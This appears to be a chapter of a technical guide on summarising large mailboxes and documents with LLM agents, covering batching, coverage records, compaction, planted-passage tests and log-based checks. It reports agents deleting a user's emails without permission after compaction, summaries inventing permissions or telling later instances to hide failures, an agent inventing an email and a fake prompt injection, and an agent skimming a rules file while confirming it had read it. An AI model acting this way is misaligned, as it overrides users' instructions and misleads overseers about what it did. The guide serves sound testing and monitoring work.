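The code should also put the notes from earlier parts at the start of the next request, so the model can interpret phrases like "the amount we agreed". These notes add at most about 4,700 tokens. Each email in an overlap gets two notes, and the code keeps one. The 100 notes total 6,000 tokens, so they can go straight into the final merge without a separate summary of the thread. With this thread, the mailbox takes eleven batches instead of ten.

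A single long document needs the same treatment at a smaller scale. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) gives an example for a model with a 1,024-token window. The code splits the document into parts of up to 900 tokens without breaking sentences, and repeats the last three sentences of each part at the start of the next. It removes near-duplicate sentences from the partial summaries before merging them.

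#### The coverage record

The coverage record is a list, kept by code, of every item and how much of it entered the context window. A few of its rows might look like this:

| Item | Total tokens | Tokens delivered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email 17, supplier, 2nd | 600 | 600 | Complete |
| Email 17, attached quotation | Unknown | 0 | File did not open |
| Email 305, landlord, 23rd | 600 | 420 | Partial |
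| Email 398, bank, 30th | 600 | 0 | Request timed out |
| All 400 emails, without attachments | 240,000 | 239,220 | 398 complete, 1 partial, 1 not read |

Attachments need their own rows, because an email can arrive complete while its attachment is lost. The code should fill in the "delivered" column from the requests it actually sent. It should then write a sentence like this one and print it with the summary:

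> This summary is based on the full text of 398 of this month's 400 emails. The agent received only part of the landlord's email of the 23rd and none of the bank's email of the 30th, and it could not open the supplier's quotation.

The code should also check that the final request contains a note for every email the record shows as fully or partly delivered, which here means 399 notes. If the harness trims the notes before the merge, some emails can no longer influence the summary, but the record will still list 398 as complete.

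### Choosing between the methods

Batching is one of several ways to handle a mailbox that is too large for the context window. The table compares five and lists how many tokens the model has to read for the 400 emails with each.

| Method | Tokens read | What it loses | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger window | 240,000 | Passages the model overlooks | The material fits, and its parts depend on each other |
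| Batches merged at the end | 264,000 | Links between batches, and most of the detail | Every item has to be included |
| Running summary | 312,000 | Early details | Later items update earlier ones |
| Separate agents | 414,000 | Links between the agents' parts | Each part needs its own searches or follow-up |
| Retrieval | 6,000 | Everything outside the selected passages | A specific question |

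These figures assume a running summary of 8,000 tokens, ten agents that each need the usual 15,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and 20 retrieved passages of 300 tokens each. They leave out the short instruction the other methods need.

A larger window is the simplest of the five options and the only one that lets the model compare any two emails directly. But the summary of a large mailbox may be no longer than that of a much smaller one, and every model Roig tested at 200,000 tokens invented more answers than it did at 32,000.

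#### Errors introduced by merging

Merging can add errors that the notes didn't contain. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify a model's hallucinations. Using Llama 3.1 models on legal and narrative texts, they got better results when the merging step also used relevant text from the source. In the mailbox example, the code could add the full text of the 100 most important emails to the final request. With the notes, that comes to 84,000 tokens, which still fits easily in the window.

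Batches need only one merge, so the model rewrites each email's content twice, first as a note and then in the summary. With a running summary, the model summarises the first batch, then reads that summary with the second batch and writes a new one, and so on, until it has rewritten its summary of the first batch nine times. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) points out the same problem when a model merges retrieved passages one after another, since each step can lose or invent something. Merging in pairs would reduce the nine rewrites to four.

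*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measured how quickly repeated summarising loses details. The researchers placed 20 project requirements in a conversation of 88 turns and had a model summarise it, continue working and summarise again. After one round 91% of the requirements were still correct, after two rounds 62% and after three 46%. Each requirement, such as using an older version of a programming language, differed from the usual choice, so an agent that lost one would tend to fall back on the usual choice.

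Repeated rewriting can also change details. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an invented example in which a user's mild preference becomes a strong one. Similarly, "the supplier hopes to deliver on the 14th" could become "the supplier will deliver on the 14th". A running summary is still reasonable for a negotiation in which each email replaces the terms of the last, provided the original emails can still be checked.

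#### Separate agents and retrieval

When code runs the batches, it decides what each request contains. Separate agents fetch their own emails, and one might stop after 25 of its 40 and report that it finished, so the coverage record has to come from each agent's tool log. Separate agents are worth the extra cost if the work goes beyond reading, for example finding the contract that an email refers to.

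Requests that run in parallel can still include context. Cim and colleagues propose a design in which each request contains the text to be summarised and everything before it. But all the earlier text has to fit in the window, so in the mailbox example this design would fail from email 296 onwards.

Retrieval needs far less processing than the other methods, but it can't justify a claim of full coverage, because the model never receives the passages that rank too low. If it returns 20 passages about deliveries and the summary states that only one supplier changed a date, that is a claim about all 400 emails. Some of the missing emails may be relevant, since a one-line "Sorry, can't do the 14th after all" may rank below a long newsletter about logistics. Retrieving more passages would eventually cover the whole mailbox, but then retrieval would no longer be selecting anything. It would be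 accurate to describe the summary as "based on the 20 passages that best matched the question".

### What compaction loses

A developer plans batches before the model reads anything, whereas compaction happens mid-session. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it usually happens when the window is 90% to 95% full. The same model usually writes the summary, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that it then receives only the compacted version.

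The summarisation prompt affects what the summary keeps. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt used in OpenAI's Codex. It instructs the model to write a concise "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task", covering progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and critical data. It doesn't instruct the model to record which material it read in full, so the summary may omit a notice that 105 emails are missing.

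In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. She had to kill the processes on her computer to stop it. Yue said that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", unlike the small test inbox she had used for weeks, and that the compaction lost her instruction to wait. She had also tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but said she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out yet.

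In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could have this effect. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it an inbox and a similar instruction not to act until told to. The harness compacted the session at 100,000 tokens, and the agent then received a scripted message to carry on, which did not give it permission to delete anything.

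| Condition | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). This makes Yue's explanation plausible but can't establish what happened in her session. The 13 deletions after the instruction was repeated suggest that losing it wasn't the only problem. The summary could also describe the task as deleting emails instead of suggesting deletions.

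In wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. When a separate program collected the instructions and attached them to each summary, more than 90% were kept. A harness for email should attach the user's request and the coverage record in the same way.

Losses like these may not affect an agent's test scores. Salle and colleagues tested five forms of compaction on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none did better than the ordinary summary. Scores mostly held up because the agents worked on files they could read again, but the rules of the task existed only in the context window. In one benchmark with three rules against cheating, about one was missing from the first summary and about two by the tenth.

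### What compaction adds

A summary can also contain things that never happened. A user of the coding tool Cursor reports in a forum thread, *Cursor's Conversation Summarization BUG*, that an agent began looking for files belonging to technology the user had never used. When the user challenged it, the agent replied that a summary of the session attributed to the user requests they had never made, such as one to create a function on Amazon's cloud service.

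In the thread, the agent blamed a bug in Cursor's summaries. Cursor's staff first rejected that and blamed Claude Code, because the user had given that program's version number. After the user confirmed that the session had run in Cursor's own command-line tool, the staff said that this was a known problem in which the model makes up content while summarising, that a newer version fixed it, and that the content did not come from another customer's data. The agent's explanation turned out to be roughly right, but it was a guess about software the agent couldn't inspect. The thread's only quotation from the summary also comes from the agent.

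*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) sorts similar failures in 29 runs. In 15 the summary changed the meaning of a constraint, in five it invented something the agent had to deliver, and in three it contradicted a tool result. In the other six it repeated one of the agent's earlier choices or presented a partial result as complete. The latter is the most important error to avoid when summarising email. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a coding agent that was supposed to leave one file alone, but the summary contained an instruction to remove a function "from everywhere", and the code broke.

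In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) measured how often summaries invent permissions or restrictions. Agents worked on synthetic office and coding tasks, each with a ledger listing what the agent was allowed to do. Partway through, the agent wrote a handoff summary, and a new instance continued with only that summary and the system prompt. A simple program flagged summaries, and two instances of Claude then read the flagged ones.

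| Model | Summaries | Invented restriction | Invented permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the unflagged summaries. In a small sample, human readers also judged more to be unsupported than the Claude readers did.

Invented permissions were rare, but they affected what the next instance did. In one case a colleague had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, and the summary mentioned only the approval. Chu reran the tasks with such sentences replaced by neutral filler, and unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. With the full history instead of a summary, there were none. Chu chose the filler comparison after seeing some of the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. The test planned in advance found no significant effect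 of invented restrictions on the next instance's actions.

Many of the invented restrictions seem to have started before the summary, when the model reasoned about a vague line in the system prompt: "Some actions need approval." More exact wording reduced the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on a fresh set of tasks.

These were small models on artificial tasks, and the new instance never received the original request, which probably gave the summary more influence than usual. Chu also relays reports from OpenAI that some summaries written by larger systems in training contained instructions to hide failures and to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says better grading lowered the rate in later training. An agent that inherits such an instruction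 may invent data even if its own input clearly shows that the data is missing.

### Hiding old tool results instead

A harness can also free space without having the model write anything. It replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and keeps the requests, the tool calls and the model's reasoning. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, compared this method with summarisation on 500 software tasks. One version of the agent kept the last ten tool results and hid the rest. The other summarised 21 turns at a time and kept the last ten turns in full.

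| Model | No reduction | Old results hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% solved | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

Either method cut the cost for these models by roughly half, except in the middle row, where summaries saved 41.5%. Hiding results was slightly cheaper, partly because agents with summaries tended to take more steps. Salle and colleagues found that, with newer models, combining the two methods also did about as well as using summaries alone.

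Neither study measured fabrication, but hiding has an advantage in avoiding it. A placeholder contains no claims about the missing text, so it can't misstate the supplier's delivery date. Hiding also leaves the tool call in place, so the agent can repeat it. Both methods in the 2025 study kept the user's original request, so they couldn't have lost an instruction like Yue's in the first message.

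An email agent has to write its note on each email before the harness hides the text, because a hidden email contributes nothing to the summary. The context also keeps growing, though more slowly, so a long session may still need compaction. Lindenbauer and colleagues got the lowest cost by hiding results first and summarising as late as possible, but they tried this with one model on 50 tasks. Coding agents also produce unusually long tool results, so the savings could be smaller for other agents.

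### Returning to the source

An agent should reread the source before making any claim about it, and should never summarise from a summary as if it were the source. If a user asks what date a supplier proposed in an email the agent read a week ago, the agent should open the email again, even if its notes give a date. Notes and compacted summaries are good for deciding which email to open.

This requires the original text to stay available outside the window. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) argues that an agent with raw copies can recover a dropped detail when a later question needs it, whereas losses accumulate when an agent summarises repeatedly without keeping copies. The agent also has to use the copies well. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction, two models did no better on one benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about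 0.24. It is safer for the code to fetch the emails a summary relies on and put them in the request.

For longer periods too, it is better to work from the notes. Merging three monthly summaries would be the quickest way to write a quarterly report, but the notes are short enough to use instead. Three months of email at this rate come to 720,000 tokens, while the 1,200 notes come to only 72,000 and fit in one request, with room for the full text of about 175 emails. If only the monthly summaries are left, the report should state that it is based on them and repeat every coverage gap they record.

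## Testing a summarising agent before relying on it

An operator who has set up batches and a coverage record still needs to know that they work, and a buyer may be unable to inspect an agent's harness. Both can test the agent with planted passages, which are invented sentences hidden in a mailbox. Nobody could guess these sentences, so an agent that reports one correctly must have received that part of the text.

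### Building and running the test

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes a simple version of this test. The researchers hid the sentence "The secret passphrase is CODE" at five positions in text from old books, with a new random code of five letters and digits each time. The model had to give the exact code, which it was very unlikely to guess because there are at least 60 million possible codes.

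A sentence that breaks the flow of a text stands out, according to *P6*, notes on a presentation about how models handle long inputs, and a sentence about passphrases looks odd in a business email. A better test sentence is one a supplier might write, such as "For the Hallam delivery, use gate code 7QK4T." Another email can give a different code for a different delivery, so that the model can't pass by repeating any code it finds. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) uses the same idea in French medical documents, pairing a fact about 200 mg of morphine with a false version that mentions 500 mg of tramadol.

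The test then has five steps:

1. Fill a test mailbox with invented emails and connect the agent to it in the usual way. Pasting the emails into a chat would bypass the email tool and any limit it has.
2. Plant one passage in the oldest email, one in the middle of the mailbox and one in the newest email. In a long email or attachment, plant one at the beginning, middle and end.
3. Run the agent below, at and above each suspected limit. If the window has room for 295 emails, try 265, 295 and 325. If a tool may cut results at 10,000 characters, try single emails of 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000.
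4. Ask for a summary that has to mention the passages, for example "Summarise each email in one line and include every gate code."
5. Ask about each passage directly: "What is the gate code for the Hallam delivery?"

The direct question matters because a summary can leave out a code that the model received. But if the tester asks it later in the same session, the harness may have trimmed the emails, or the agent may open the email again. It is safer to add the question to the end of the saved request that produced the summary and send that to the model with its tools switched off.

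Where the misses fall suggests a cause:

| Passages the agent misses | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The oldest, above a certain length | The harness or server drops old messages |
| The middle, above a certain length | A limit keeps both ends of a tool result, or the model overlooked the passage |
| The end of a document, above a certain length | A file reader stops at a fixed length |
| Different ones in each run | The model overlooks text |

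Early long-context models were worst at finding facts in the middle of their input. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports that Claude 2.1 found only 27% of planted facts in one test, whereas OpenAI later reported that GPT-4.1 found every planted fact anywhere in a million tokens. Because newer models rarely miss a simple planted sentence, a miss is now fairly good evidence that the model never received it.

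A pass is much weaker evidence that the summary is good. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Such models still score almost perfectly on finding planted facts, but finding a planted gate code is easier than working out which of three emails contains the supplier's final offer.

### Three controls

#### Titles only

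The operator removes the body of every email, leaves the senders and subject lines, and asks for the same summary. With the bodies gone, no gate code should appear in it. The other lines show how convincing the agent's guesses are. If colleagues accept 80% of these guessed lines and 85% of the lines in the real summary, their approval is weak evidence that the agent read the emails.

A model's guess about a text it hasn't read can be convincing. *Doctor Fry's test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test using a 1977 biography of a headmaster, which was printed in 2,000 copies and apparently never digitised. The writer asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol what it made of the biographer's description of Fry's cricket. At its highest reasoning setting, the model called the description "slightly generous" and explained why the biographer might have exaggerated. It had found some facts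 about Fry's cricket online, but the writer reports that its comments on the book were almost entirely wrong. The model never admitted that it couldn't access the book, whatever the reasoning setting. When the writer added a request for humility, it admitted this at only one setting.

The test consisted of one question about one book. The writer also withholds the details of the errors to reuse the test, so nobody else can check the marking without finding a copy of the book.

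#### An empty document

In this control, the email tool returns an email with an empty body and no error, and the agent should say that the email is empty. *What Claude Saw Below* describes Reddit users who sent Claude Opus 5 only the words "see the below —". The replies they shared included answers to questions nobody had asked. OpenAI's test with missing images, described earlier, is a larger version of this control.

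An agent that fails the empty-document control isn't ready for use. The operator should also test the agent on a short mailbox that arrives complete, since an agent that always reports failure would pass the empty-document control.

#### An unpublished text

A model may answer questions about a famous text from memory. The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word* reports that researchers got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce two entire novels almost verbatim, including the first Harry Potter book.

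A model can pass a test on well-known text without reading it if the answers were in its training data. In February 2026, in a Hacker News thread started by HellsMaddy (2026), *Claude Opus 4.6*, a user called ck_one reported that Opus 4.6 found 49 of the 50 officially documented spells when given the first four Harry Potter books, about 733,000 tokens. Another user objected that the model's training data surely contained the list used to check the answer.

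AI Fire's *Stop Trusting AI With Your Data* (2026) describes a better-controlled version, in which researchers hid two invented spells, Fumbus and Driplo, in all seven books. Claude had listed 82 real spells, but according to the article, every model missed both invented ones. The story remains unconfirmed because AI Fire does not name the researchers or provide prompts or logs, and ck_one's comment does not mention invented spells.

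Even if the claim is true, it doesn't prove AI Fire's suggestion that the models ignored the text in favour of memory. By ck_one's count, the seven books come to about 1.75 million tokens, more than the 1 million that Anthropic's largest context windows hold. The models may never have received the pages with the invented spells, and nobody can tell without a log of the requests.

A model can't answer a question about a random code from memory, even if the code is placed in a famous text. To judge the rest of the summary, the tester needs text that the model did not see in training, such as invented emails. Recently published novels are an option for testers who prefer real prose. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) used such novels with pairs of claims about the same event, one true and one false. If the model has to judge both claims correctly to score, random guessing succeeds a quarter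 of the time instead of half.

### Telling unread passages from overlooked ones

When the agent misses a passage, the tester first searches the saved request for the code. A code without spaces or punctuation is easy to find even after software has reformatted the email. The tester then sends the model only that email and the same question.

| Code in the saved request? | Model finds it in the email alone? | Meaning |
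|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Unread: find the tool or harness step that dropped it |
| Yes | Yes | Probably overlooked: try smaller batches or another model |
| Yes | No | The model can't answer even without the long input: check the wording |
| No | No | Unread, and the wording may also be at fault |

The second row includes "probably" because the server can still truncate a request after the harness sends it. Comparing the server's token count with the count for the request as sent shows whether this happened.

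The rerun would also have been useful in the New Mexico demonstration, where the model gave the same wrong answer about Part III of the poem at both of the larger window sizes. If the model had been given only Part III, a correct answer would have suggested that the length of the input caused the error, while another wrong answer would have suggested a problem with the question or the model.

### A truncation test that could not give an answer

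*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared harnesses for coding agents. In a side experiment, Arjmandi lowered one harness's limit on tool output from 100,000 bytes to 30,000 on 12 tasks with two models. Cost and token use barely changed, and the August version of the paper treated this as evidence that the higher limit did not explain the harness's cost.

In September, Arjmandi withdrew that conclusion. The logs had kept only 2,000-character previews of tool results and no record of their full length, so it may be that no result exceeded 30,000 bytes and the lower limit had no effect. The experiment was also too small: for one model, the data were consistent with anything from a 20% saving to a 53% increase in cost. The experiment also ran on a different day from the main study, with fewer runs at once, so the limit was not the only difference between the two.

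If the agent finds all three passages in a mailbox of 325 emails, the harness may have handled the overflow well, or the limit may be higher than the tester thought, so nothing was cut. For every tool call, the log should therefore record the length of the original output, the length that the harness passed on and whether a limit applied. If the log shows no cut, the tester should add emails until the harness cuts something.

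### How many passages to plant

Suppose the agent summarises 20 test mailboxes of normal length, each with three planted passages, and finds all 60. If the true miss rate is *p* and each passage is an independent trial, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^60. At a miss rate of 5%, it is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. A perfect score therefore narrowly rules out a 5% miss rate at the usual 95% confidence level, but does not rule out 4%.

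| Passages planted | Missed | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

If the agent misses none of the passages, dividing 3 by the number of passages gives nearly the same answer. At a miss rate of 5%, the agent would miss about 20 emails in a mailbox of 400.

The uncertainty is larger if the trials aren't independent. The three passages in one mailbox go through the same tool and often the same request, so one fault can remove all of them. For this reason, Arjmandi calculated his margins of error from tasks rather than individual runs. Counting the 20 mailboxes instead of the 60 passages is more cautious and raises the limit from 4.9% to 14%. The limit for the middle position alone is also 14%, because only 20 passages were there. Running one mailbox 60 times would show little about any other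 mailbox.

Finding a fixed limit takes far fewer runs than finding occasional oversights. If a harness always drops the oldest emails when there are more than 295, one run with 325 emails should reveal it. But a model that overlooks one email in a hundred could easily pass a test with 60 passages.

### Scoring the replies

Each direct answer counts as correct coverage, an honest failure report or a fabrication. The table shows two hypothetical agents that each answered 100 questions, some about passages the harness had cut.

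| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct coverage | 80 | 82 |
| Honest failure report | 18 | 1 |
| Fabrication | 2 | 17 |

Agent B scores two points higher on accuracy, but 17 of the 99 answers it gave as fact were false, against 2 of 82 for agent A. Users of A know which 18 emails to open, while users of B can't tell which 17 answers to distrust.

In *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, Hetzscholdt (2026) argues that developers tolerate made-up answers because users see and criticise a refusal, while a made-up answer looks like success. *P6* reports that models differed in Chroma's tests, with Claude models more likely to admit uncertainty and GPT models giving the most confident wrong answers. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may have changed.

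A summary can also omit a planted passage without saying so. The tester should count these omissions separately and ask the agent directly about the passage to see whether it can supply it, admits that it can't, or invents one.

A program can do most of the scoring, but it has to compare each answer with the correct one, not just check that the answer appears somewhere in the text. When the University of New Mexico asked what a voice whispers in Part I of Wilde's poem, the model with the smallest window answered with material from Part VI. In an email test, the equivalent error is giving a real gate code for the wrong delivery, which counts as a fabrication. Testers should also check that the program passes a handwritten summary that contains every code and fails one that contains none.

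The results for each length and position should be kept separate, because an overall average can hide large differences. In Arjmandi's main study, two harnesses running Opus 4.8 differed by only about one percentage point overall, but one led by 9 points on one type of task and trailed by almost 24 on another.

### When to repeat the test

A new version of a model can be better or worse at this than the previous one. In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic claims that the model picks up buried details its predecessor would miss. In Roig's tests, however, GLM 4.6 invented answers more often than GLM 4.5.

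The model can also change without the operator knowing, because some providers replace the version behind an unchanged name. Arjmandi had a program check the model identifier from the server before each stage of the study. Asking the model about itself was less useful, because DeepSeek's model gave three different dates for the end of its training data across several checks.

The operator should repeat the test after an update to the harness or a tool, since either can introduce a limit or change an existing one, and whenever the usual length of the material changes. An agent that passes every test on 280 emails a month could start losing text when the mailbox grows past 295. After a small update, a routine check needs only three mailboxes (below, at and above the limit), with new codes each time. After a change of model, the operator should run the full set again, because three mailboxes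 are too few to show whether the new model overlooks more than the old one.

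## Checking a finished summary against what was read

To find out whether a particular summary is sound, someone has to compare it with the text the model received when writing it. Tests on invented mailboxes show only how an agent usually behaves.

### A warning about an email nobody sent

In 2026 a developer writing for madewithlove, a software company, described an agent that handles the developer's email. Each new message starts an unattended run of Claude Code, which reads the message, files it and sends a short summary to the developer's phone. One Sunday the developer received a summary with a warning about a prompt injection, text with instructions meant to take control of an agent. The developer searched the inbox and found no such email. The only message from around that time was a registration confirmation for an online AI conference.

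Claude Code keeps a transcript of every run, so the developer could reconstruct what had happened:

1. The model looked for the email-reading script in the wrong folder, and the command failed.
2. In about 90 seconds it made more than 25 further calls, such as printing "hello" or the date. None of them helped it read the email.
3. It then found the script, which returned the full email, about 52 KB of data. Claude Code saved this to a file and gave the model a 2 KB preview, with a note that the rest was on disk.
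4. The preview included the line `body.size: 0`. The field with the actual text came later, in the part that Claude Code had cut.
5. Gmail returns the text of an email in base64, an encoding that has to be reversed before anyone can read it. The model had no encoded text to reverse, so it invented an email, encoded that and ran a real decoding program on it.
6. The program returned the invented email, and the model reported the prompt injection in it.

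A body size of 0 is normal for a message made up of several parts and doesn't mean the email is empty. Google's *REST Resource*, a page of the Gmail documentation, notes that the body data of such a container may be empty, and Google's *Class MessagePart* describes the separate `parts` field for its contents. The preview was therefore accurate, but it covered only about 4% of the result. The model also had a note giving the location of the file with the rest, but never opened it.

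The transcript proves that the model wrote the email itself, because the encoded text first appears in the model's own command. Someone without the transcript could still notice, as the developer did, that the fake email included the name of one of the developer's real projects, which isn't in the conference confirmation. The model probably took the name from elsewhere in its context window.

As the developer mostly acknowledges, we can only guess why the model did this, because the transcript didn't include its hidden reasoning. The developer suspects that the failed calls left the model in a "degraded state", that its training data contained many examples of email agents under attack, and that cautionary instructions in the email-reading setup made an attack seem even more likely. A single run can't confirm the last idea, but it would be easy to test by replaying the same preview many times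 with and without the warnings.

The developer also argues, too strongly, that a model with a gap will always fill it. In an experiment described below, two models declined to answer in 48 of 50 runs when their document tools returned nothing. An empty result alone doesn't usually lead to an invention like this one.

### Comparing the summary with the log

The most reliable check doesn't depend on how convincing the summary is. For each item in the summary, code looks up how much of that item entered the context window. It can use the coverage record or, if there isn't one, the harness's log of tool results and requests. Applied to the coverage record from the mailbox example, the check might give these results:

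| Line in the summary | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier proposes delivery on the 14th | The whole email | Passes this check |
| Supplier's quotation is valid for 30 days | None of the attachment | No support |
| Landlord needs access on Friday | 420 of 600 tokens | Depends on whether those 420 mention it |
| Bank has approved the new card | None of the email | No support |

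The summary's line about the quotation is true, since the file's footer limits the price to 30 days. But unless the supplier's email repeats that limit, the model guessed a common period and happened to be right. Someone who compared the summary with the attachment would find no error, and the agent could make the same guess next month about a quotation that is valid for 14 days.

The check has to compare how much text the model read with how much there was, because a successful tool call doesn't mean that the model received everything. In *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a programmer describes an automatic reminder for Claude to reread a file of coding rules and confirm that it had. Claude called the file reader and wrote the confirmation each time, but it limited the number of lines it read. Seven successive calls returned 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines,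 and all seven would have passed a log check that looked only for a call to the file reader. The programmer estimates that Claude skipped four-fifths of the file.

Claude had read the whole file earlier in that session, when the reminder went off twice in a row, so some of the rules may still have been in the context window. The operator therefore also has to check the request that produced the summary.

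Where a harness saves long results to a file, the operator can search the log for the notice it leaves. In one LangChain harness, the notice begins "Tool result too large" and gives the path of the saved file, followed by a preview of the beginning and end (LangChain, *TOO LARGE TOOL MSG*). If no later call opens that file, the model saw only the preview. Otherwise, code can add up the line ranges that later calls read. In the madewithlove case, the same search would have found a saved 52 KB file that no call had opened.

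#### Detecting skipped reading from tool calls

Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, studied log checks on an agent that extracts values from datasheets, which list an electronic component's specifications. They work at the chipmaker Infineon, which runs such an agent for its engineers. While choosing a model for it, they found that one from the Qwen family gave correct values for every question without opening a datasheet. A setting meant to guarantee well-formed answers had forced the model to begin in the answer format, which blocked the token that starts a tool call. The model answered anyway and invented passages of source text to go with the values.

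The usual test compares the answers with the datasheet, and the model passed it. Ye and Lin found the problem by reading the log of tool calls, then wrote two rules to detect similar cases automatically. One flags a run in which the agent never called a tool to read the datasheet. The other flags a run in which it read something but never searched the full text or extracted a table, the steps it would use to double-check.

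The rules raised no false alarms on 207 ordinary runs with correct answers. Those runs covered only 25 questions, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11% per question. The rules also detected all 50 faults that Ye and Lin planted, but this was guaranteed because they planted the faults by removing the tools that the rules check for.

Both rules fail if the agent reads the wrong document. Ye and Lin tested two situations, with 50 runs per situation across Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 combined. In one, every tool returned empty content, and in the other, the tools worked but returned the datasheet for a different component.

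| What the tools returned | Runs | Answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| The wrong datasheet | 50 | 6 | 0 |

For all six answers in the second row, the agent read the wrong datasheet and reported its contents accurately. Neither rule could flag these answers, because the agent had used its tools correctly.

An email agent could make this mistake by opening last month's message from the same supplier. The log would show a complete read, and the summary would give last month's delivery date. Code can prevent this by comparing the email identifier in the tool call with that of the email the summary line describes, which is another reason to number the notes.

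### Looking for each claim in the text

A model can receive an entire email and still misreport it, so the next check is whether the summary's claims appear in the text. Dates, amounts, names and quotations are easiest to check because code can search for them.

Searching the source for a summary's quotations is an especially useful check. When the agent in Ye and Lin's test had the wrong datasheet, it supplied a quotation in 11 runs, and none of the 11 appeared in the correct datasheet. In another test, they gave the models no document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 17 of the 25 questions and got seven right, apparently from memory, but it invented a quotation for each of those seven. Comparing the seven values with the datasheet would have found no errors, but searching for the quotations exposed all seven answers.

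In an exact search, a short number often matches by accident, as "1" does inside "1.7". To measure accidental matches, Ye and Lin paired questions with answers to other questions, and 2.2% of the mismatched pairs from Claude still passed. In a mailbox, "14" will turn up in dozens of emails, so code should look for "the 14th" only in the supplier's email. An exact search also misses faithful paraphrases, so code can send a line that fails the search to a person instead of deleting it.

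The program also has to report when a search finds nothing. In three runs of Infineon's live service that Ye and Lin audited, 17 of 84 extracted values could not be found again in the source document. The service flagged none of them, because it raised a flag only if the search program crashed. An operator who saw no flags would have assumed that every value was in the document.

#### The monitoring agent

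Kaynar and colleagues built this kind of check into a monitoring agent and tried it on their tasks with faulty tools. The monitor runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four it supervised. Once a visible error has occurred, it reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor goes through these checks:

- Code extracts the main values in the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool result.
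- If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
- For a sum, average or count, code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before the first check can reject the answer, so that a correct total isn't mistaken for an invention.
- Only then does the language model look at the answer, to decide whether it addresses the question.

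The agent can revise a rejected answer once. Kaynar and colleagues also tested a version that skipped the last step and checked the final answer with code alone.

| Result | No monitor | Full monitor | Without the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all faults | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Fabricated, all faults | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Fabricated, partial data | 38.3% | 32.1% | 40.7% |

The monitor reduced fabrication by more than a third overall but by only about a sixth when a tool returned partial data. One reason is that partial data causes no visible error. In 224 of the 324 runs assigned that fault, the monitor never acted.

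The other reason would still apply even if the monitor reviewed every run. In the revenue task described earlier, code that adds up the truncated rows gets the same wrong total as the agent and accepts the answer. Comparing an answer with the fragment it was calculated from can't reveal that the rest is missing.

To check a detail in an email summary, such as a delivery date, code should search both the text the model received and the complete mailbox. If the date appears in neither, the model probably invented it. If it appears only in the complete mailbox, the model either guessed correctly or got it from another source. To check a total, the code has to calculate it from the mail server's own list of emails.

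Some claims can't be confirmed by any single passage. For example, "No customer complained this month" is a claim about all 400 emails being summarised. If the coverage record shows that the model received only 295 of them, the claim should be removed or limited to those 295. Searching the summary for words such as "only", "none", "all" and "most" helps find such claims.

The monitor's first check is also too lenient for a long summary, because it rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in the tool results. A summary with one correct date and 399 invented lines would pass. An operator who adapts this check should apply it to each line separately.

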